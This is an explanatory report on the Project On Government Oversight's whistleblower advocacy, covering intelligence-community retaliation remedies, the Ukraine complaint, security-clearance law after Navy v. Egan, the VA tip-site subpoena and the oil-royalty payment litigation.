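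The Merit Systems Protection Board could order the Interior Department to reinstate Keller, but at the CIA, the agency that retaliated decides whether to remedy the retaliation. Hempowicz told the House in 2020 that agency heads could ignore the panels "without consequence". This was a slight exaggeration, because the intelligence community's inspector general must report the recommendations and the agencies' responses to the congressional intelligence committees each year. An agency head who keeps refusing might face political consequences, but these would not reinstate Keller.

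In July 2013 POGO and five other groups wrote to the director of national intelligence, warning that formal rights without effective enforcement could be "a dangerous trap" for people who relied on them. The groups wanted inspectors general to recommend a remedy whenever they found retaliation, and to be able to protect the employee while the case continued. They also objected to letting a panel of "non-jurists" alone decide appeals. But in 2017 Hempowicz told Congress that the directive was working, and cited a complaint against the NSA's own inspector general.

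In 2014 Congress put the main protections of PPD-19 into law, so a later president could no longer revoke them, and extended protection to reports made to the intelligence committees. The security clearance provisions gave employees no right to sue and ruled out judicial review. The 1998 procedure for urgent concerns also stayed in place. In written answers that the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) published, POGO complained that this older, more complicated route overlapped with the newer protections.

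### The Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden and his son. The case tested the channel for reporting to Congress and showed that it had the same weakness as the review panels, since an inspector general could not make the agency act on the inspector general's conclusions.

Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent. On August 26 he wrote to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, who had seven days to send the complaint to Congress. Maguire consulted the White House, which told him that executive privilege covered much of it. On September 3 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that he did not have to forward the complaint, because the president was not a member of the intelligence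 community and his phone call was not an intelligence activity. Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed, but they did not receive it until September 25, about three weeks late.

POGO and its partners argued that Maguire had disregarded the "black and white requirements" of the law. The inspectors general's council, joined by 67 inspectors general, also called the legal opinion wrong. But the law was less clear than POGO suggested. One definition of an urgent concern covered only activities "within the responsibility and authority" of the director of national intelligence, and as DeVine pointed out, the law did not say who decides whether a credible complaint is urgent. Atkinson had counterarguments, including the director's role in election security. Still, Maguire could take the narrower reading, and neither Atkinson nor the whistleblower could appeal.

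In a letter that DeVine cited, Atkinson also told the House Intelligence Committee that Maguire had departed from past practice. Earlier directors had sent complaints to Congress even when the inspector general did not think them urgent, so the system had depended on goodwill. In its letter, POGO asked Congress to let whistleblowers and the inspector general go straight to the intelligence committees, and to give an independent reviewer the power to reverse retaliation. House and Senate bills for fiscal 2021 would have widened access to the committees and let inspectors general decide what was urgent, but Congress left those provisions out of the final act. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, a later POGO fact sheet, asked for access to any committee with jurisdiction over the subject.

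The law's defenders would say that these steps keep secrets safe, as Congress designed them to do. POGO replies that people who don't trust the official channel are more likely to go to the press, where the government can't control what comes out. That is plausible, but hard to test.

### Security clearances and Navy v. Egan

If Keller's job requires a security clearance, an agency that wants to get rid of her may not need to demote her. It can revoke her clearance and then dismiss her for not having one.

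The Supreme Court made security clearance denials difficult to challenge in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could review whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but not whether it had been right to deny the clearance. The justices reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about someone's future behavior, and that the executive branch is best placed to make it. They left room for Congress to allow broader review.

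The Federal Circuit later extended the idea to people who never see classified information. *Conyers* concerned an accounting technician and a commissary employee at the Defense Department, whose jobs the department had labeled "sensitive". A panel ruled in 2012 that the Board could not review the merits of a decision that someone was ineligible for such a job, and the full court agreed in 2013. Canterbury called the first ruling "foolhardy" and said it stripped hundreds of thousands of civil servants of their rights. Hempowicz later told Congress that an agency could now use the label as a pretext for firing a whistleblower.

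POGO raised the issue again in September 2025, in testimony at a House task force hearing on unidentified anomalous phenomena, the official term for UFOs. POGO asked Congress to overturn *Egan* by statute and to let independent adjudicators hear the retaliation cases of intelligence and military whistleblowers and grant them timely relief. It also called for closing the gaps in contractor law and repeated its requests for jury trials and a fairer burden of proof for service members.

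The hardest objection concerns the burden of proof. Agencies are supposed to grant a clearance only when doing so is clearly consistent with national security, so any doubt counts against the employee. In its 2019 letter, POGO asked for the Whistleblower Protection Act's burdens of proof to apply to retaliatory clearance decisions. Under that standard, once Keller had linked her report to the loss of her clearance, an agency could lose the case even if it had real doubts about her that it could not prove.

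Congress could limit the damage by letting an adjudicator award a whistleblower money or a transfer to unclassified work without restoring her access to secrets. The 2025 testimony did not cover such options or who the independent adjudicators would be. In 2013, POGO and its partners did point out that courts can hear classified evidence in closed session, which partly addresses the concern about leaks.

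### Employees of AI companies

Contractor law can cover employees of AI companies that do federal work, if what they report falls within the listed categories. Those who work for intelligence agencies have only the weaker protections of the 2018 law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect AI workers whether or not their employer has a federal contract. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October 2026. POGO is not among the 22 listed signers of a June 2025 letter backing the bill. When POGO welcomed the contractor bill in July 2026, it noted that the government increasingly relies on contractors for "significant, often sensitive work", but did not mention AI companies.

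## How has POGO helped individual whistleblowers, and what did it risk?

POGO can keep a whistleblower's name secret, publish what the person found, and take the evidence to its contacts in Congress, but it can't make an agency give the person their job back. It also has no attorney-client privilege, so its promise of confidentiality depends on its willingness to defy officials with legal powers. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tested that willingness in 2014.

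### The veterans' tip site

That spring, the VA faced accusations that its hospitals had falsified records of patients' wait times. On May 15, POGO and Iraq and Afghanistan Veterans of America opened a website where people could report problems confidentially. POGO reported that about 700 people had written in by June 9 and that about a quarter of the tips came from current or former VA staff. The total later passed 800. If that share held steady, only about 200 of these people had worked at the VA, though POGO has sometimes called all of them whistleblowers.

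On May 30, the department's inspector general subpoenaed everything POGO had received, from employees or anyone else, about waiting times and access to care at any VA facility. POGO had two weeks to comply.

POGO refused to comply with the subpoena on June 9. In its letter to the inspector general, POGO (2014) argued that the First Amendment's freedom of association protected its sources' identities, because they had joined with it to expose the VA's failures. It also claimed the privilege that reporters assert for their confidential sources. It called the subpoena a "fishing expedition" because the inspector general had not shown that he couldn't get the information elsewhere. POGO added that inspectors general cannot promise anonymity, since the law lets them name an employee when they decide that disclosure is unavoidable.

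The claim to a reporter's privilege was weaker than the letter made it look. POGO quoted *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), in which the Supreme Court wrote favorably of confidential sources but ruled that the reporters had to testify before grand juries.

Richard Griffin, the acting inspector general, defended the subpoena in a letter to Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican. According to The Washington Times (2014), he wrote that felony charges could follow if federal investigators confirmed the allegations. He said his office had not known about the tip site and had acted after Brian told the *Arizona Republic* that whistleblowers had described manipulated data to POGO. His office's hotline had received more than 10,500 tips since April.

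That last figure supports POGO's position, because an office with 10,500 tips of its own had less need of another 700. But some of POGO's sources said they did not trust the inspector general, so POGO may have held evidence that he could not get any other way. POGO offered to describe the complaints in general terms, which would have alerted him to problems without identifying the witnesses prosecutors would need.

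The inspector general's office dropped the demand in August 2015. POGO (2015) noted that Senator Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican, had questioned Linda Halliday, the deputy inspector general, about the subpoena at a hearing less than two weeks earlier. POGO had kept its promise, but no court had ruled on its argument. If a judge had ordered it to comply, its staff would have had to choose between exposing their sources and being held in contempt of court.

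### The oil royalty payments

POGO took a bigger risk in the 1990s, when it shared the proceeds of a lawsuit with two men who had advised the government on oil.

Companies that drill on federal and Indian land owe a royalty, a share of the oil's value. They commonly based that value on "posted prices", which oil buyers announced themselves and critics said were below the market price. If the royalty is one-eighth, each dollar taken off the price of a barrel costs the public $125,000 per million barrels.

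In December 1993, Henry Banta, POGO's chairman, introduced Brian to Robert Berman, a senior economist at the Interior Department, and Robert Speir, an oil market specialist at the Energy Department. Brian then had 20 to 30 phone calls with Berman about royalties, according to the appeals judge Garland (2006), in *United States of America, Appellee v. Project on Government Oversight, Appellant*. POGO also received a leaked memo by Berman. It published four reports on royalties. In June 1997, after concluding that the government was unlikely to act, it sued the major oil companies under the False Claims Act.

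The **False Claims Act** lets private parties sue companies in the government's name for defrauding it. The court keeps the case secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty, and the private plaintiff receives a share of what the government recovers.

In the earlier example, a contractor billed the Interior Department $2 million for repairs nobody made. If a private plaintiff sued and won, the company would owe $6 million before penalties. Private plaintiffs in the oil cases received about 15 percent of the recovery, which here would be $900,000.

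The Justice Department joined the oil litigation in February 1998, and the settlements eventually reached $440 million. Mobil settled first, for $45 million, and POGO received $1.2 million.

POGO asked Berman in 1996 to join the suit as a plaintiff, but he declined. POGO says both officials feared retaliation. Instead, POGO promised each of them a third of any money it won, and the three parties put this in writing in January 1998. In November 1998, POGO paid $383,600 to Berman, who still worked at the Interior Department, and the same amount to Speir, who had retired the year before. Berman's check described the money as a "Public Service Award". Each payment was larger than POGO's annual budget, then about $300,000.

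### Congress and the courts

The press reported the payments in April 1999, and a House subcommittee held hearings on them in May 2000. Its chairman, Barbara Cubin, a Wyoming Republican, complained that POGO had defied the committee's subpoenas. In the House Committee on Resources' *Oversight Hearings to Examine the Laws, Policies, Practices, and Operations* (2000), she asked the audience to imagine that Exxon or Shell had secretly promised federal oil advisers a third of what it saved on royalties. She said that everyone would call those advisers the company's "silent partners", and that POGO's money had made Berman and Speir silent partners too. She added that two other men, who had filed a similar suit 16 months before POGO did, were the real whistleblowers.

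POGO says the oil industry's allies in Congress struck back by harassing it with subpoenas, trying to hold it in contempt, and pressing the Justice Department to investigate.

The Justice Department sued POGO and Berman, but not Speir, in January 2003. It relied on a law that forbids anyone outside the government to pay executive branch employees for their government work, so the outcome depended on whether POGO had paid Berman for his government work. The department said Berman had earned the money by doing his job as an economist. POGO said it had rewarded him for whistleblowing that went beyond his job.

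A district judge ruled for the government without a trial in 2004. The appeals court reversed the ruling two years later because the case depended on whether Berman and Brian were telling the truth, which a jury had to decide. Even so, Garland wrote that the government had "a strong case" and that POGO might have "an uphill battle".

The jury found against both defendants in February 2008. Judge John Bates ordered Berman to pay a penalty equal to everything he had received, but fined POGO only $120,000. POGO published the court's explanation that the group had made the payment "openly and in good faith".

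In August 2010 the appeals court threw out the verdict because Bates had told the jury that what the defendants knew or intended did not matter. According to the Office of Government Ethics' summary, *U.S. v. Project on Gov't Oversight* (2010), the government had to prove that POGO intended to pay Berman for government work and that the work was actually part of his government job.

The second trial took place in December 2012, weeks after President Obama signed the 2012 Act. The Justice Department's lawyer told the jury, "You can call it whistleblowing. It was his job to do this," according to the Associated Press' *Mistrial declared in case of watchdog group*. Seven of the eight jurors sided with the government, but the verdict had to be unanimous, so the judge declared a mistrial.

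On January 3, 2013, the department said it would not try the case again. The Associated Press' *US won't retry watchdog whistle-blower case* reported that Bates asked POGO's lawyer whether he was happy to escape "by the skin of one juror", and the lawyer replied that "it only takes one."

POGO therefore ended the case with no judgment against it and no penalty to pay, though no jury had cleared it. Bates had already ruled against Berman in March 2012, finding that he broke his duty of loyalty to the government by taking a stake in POGO's lawsuit without disclosing it. The mistrial did not affect that separate claim, which didn't depend on what POGO was paying for. The appeals court upheld the order in August 2014, according to the legal research service Midpage (2014), and Berman, who was by then representing himself, had to give up the full $383,600.

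### Was the payment improper?

POGO's claim that it acted openly is partly right. Before POGO paid Berman, its lawyer told the federal prosecutor on the oil case about the plan, which suggests that POGO was not trying to hide a bribe. Nobody at the Justice Department told POGO to stop. POGO also filed the appropriate tax forms, and it says it planned a press conference but canceled it at the department's request.

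But in *Report on an Inquiry into Payments*, written for the Senate energy committee, Thompson (2000) found that POGO did not publicly acknowledge the payments until the press had revealed them. He thought the "public service award" label was implausible because the parties had agreed on the split about two years before POGO paid.

Thompson also raised a conflict of interest involving Banta, whose law firm represented California. The state receives a share of federal royalties from oil produced there, so it would benefit from a higher valuation. Thompson could not compel anyone to testify, and POGO's officials refused to be interviewed, so he could say only that the payments "may" have influenced the department's new royalty rule.

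His report is also not entirely consistent. He argues that Berman was not a whistleblower, partly because Berman did not work on oil royalties for most of the ten years the award covered. If he did not, it is harder to see the money as pay for a decade of government work on royalties.

The conflict of interest is the more convincing charge. Around the time POGO decided to share its winnings, Berman helped draft a memo on the new royalty rule. The government said he had suggested changes to protect the litigation over royalties. Bates (2007), in *United States v. Project on Gov't Oversight*, recorded Berman's reply that he had taken the same position since 1986, long before he had any money at stake. That is a fair answer about his motives, but he still had a conflict of interest, because the department was taking his advice on royalties without knowing that he stood to gain from a lawsuit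 about them.

Brian seems to have believed that the department did know. She testified that Berman had told her his ethics officer had approved the payment, and the appeals court gave that some weight in 2006. Berman later conceded that he had never asked the officer. Her account supports POGO's claim of good faith, but it also suggests that POGO was careless, because it could have asked to see the approval in writing before paying a federal employee more than its own annual budget.

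*POGO loses suit over payment to whistleblower*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, criticized the 2008 verdict and noted that the two men could have joined the suit themselves. That would have been a more open way to reward them, because their names would have been in the court file and the Justice Department would have known of their stake from the start. The private arrangement spared them that exposure for a while, but it left Berman with a secret financial interest that cost him the whole award.

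POGO's defense was also awkward given its lobbying. It was campaigning in Congress to protect employees who report wrongdoing as part of their normal duties, but had to argue in court that Berman's reports were *not* part of his duties. The two positions are compatible because one concerns retaliation and the other concerns pay, but the jurors may have found it hard to distinguish whistleblowing from doing one's job.

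### Two intelligence cases

Mike Helms, a civilian intelligence specialist with the Army, suffered a severe brain injury in 2004 when a roadside bomb hit his vehicle in Iraq. Defense Department policy entitled him to the same medical care as a soldier, but the military refused to provide it. He had to buy his own plane ticket home, and Walter Reed Army Medical Center turned him away. He then told reporters and congressional offices what had happened.

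His superiors began investigating an unauthorized computer system he had set up and revoked his security clearance. The Army suspended him without pay and fired him in November 2009, according to Ditz in *Army Took Revenge Against Wounded Whistle-Blower*.

In 2010, POGO obtained and published a report by the Defense Department's inspector general, which concluded that officials had revoked Helms's clearance because of his whistleblowing. The finding did not restore his career, which POGO's *Wounded Whistleblower's Story of Retaliation Underscores Need for Reforms* described as still "in limbo".

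POGO used the case to promote the bill that became the 2012 Act, and Canterbury said the bill would go a long way toward stopping this kind of reprisal. But the final Act left out security clearances, so it did not protect people like Helms as POGO had hoped. PPD-19 did create a way to appeal, and the intelligence community's inspector general later sent Helms's case back for another investigation. A decade after his disclosures, he told Truthout that he was "still waiting for justice" (*Pentagon, CIA Instructed to Reinvestigate Whistleblower Cases*).

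The second case concerned George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, who had said in 2014 that Edward Snowden could have come to him. An NSA employee had complained that nobody was properly investigating possible misconduct by senior officials over the funding of a conference in Nashville. The employee was then denied a job in Ellard's investigations office and alleged retaliation.

The Defense Department's inspector general did not substantiate the claim. The employee appealed under PPD-19, and three inspectors general from other agencies formed the first External Review Panel. In May 2016 they found that Ellard had retaliated, and the NSA's director proposed to fire him.

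The government had not published the finding. POGO learned of it from anonymous sources and broke the story that December in *NSA Watchdog Removed for Whistleblower Retaliation*. The headline was slightly overstated, because Ellard had lost his post as inspector general but was still an NSA employee, on leave while he appealed to the secretary of defense. Hempowicz cited this case in 2017 as evidence that the directive was working.

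The Pentagon then cleared Ellard, rejecting the panel's finding that POGO had exposed. Ellard's lawyer said that an assistant secretary of defense had dismissed the panel's evidence as "circumstantial and speculative" and found that Ellard had played no role in the hiring decision. The Libertarian Institute's *The Curious Case Of Ex-NSA Inspector General George Ellard* (2017) reported that he still worked for the NSA and was teaching at the National War College. Neither the panel's report nor the Pentagon's memo is public, so outsiders can't judge which was right.

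As a remedy, the NSA gave the employee a job in the investigations office, according to Just Security's *Whistleblower Reinstated in Job in Test Case for NSA and Intelligence Community*. In a statement to Government Executive for *Why the NSA Inspector General Lost His Job (and Wants It Back)* (2016), he credited the PPD-19 process and the office of the intelligence community's inspector general. The panel had ruled for him seven months before POGO published its story.
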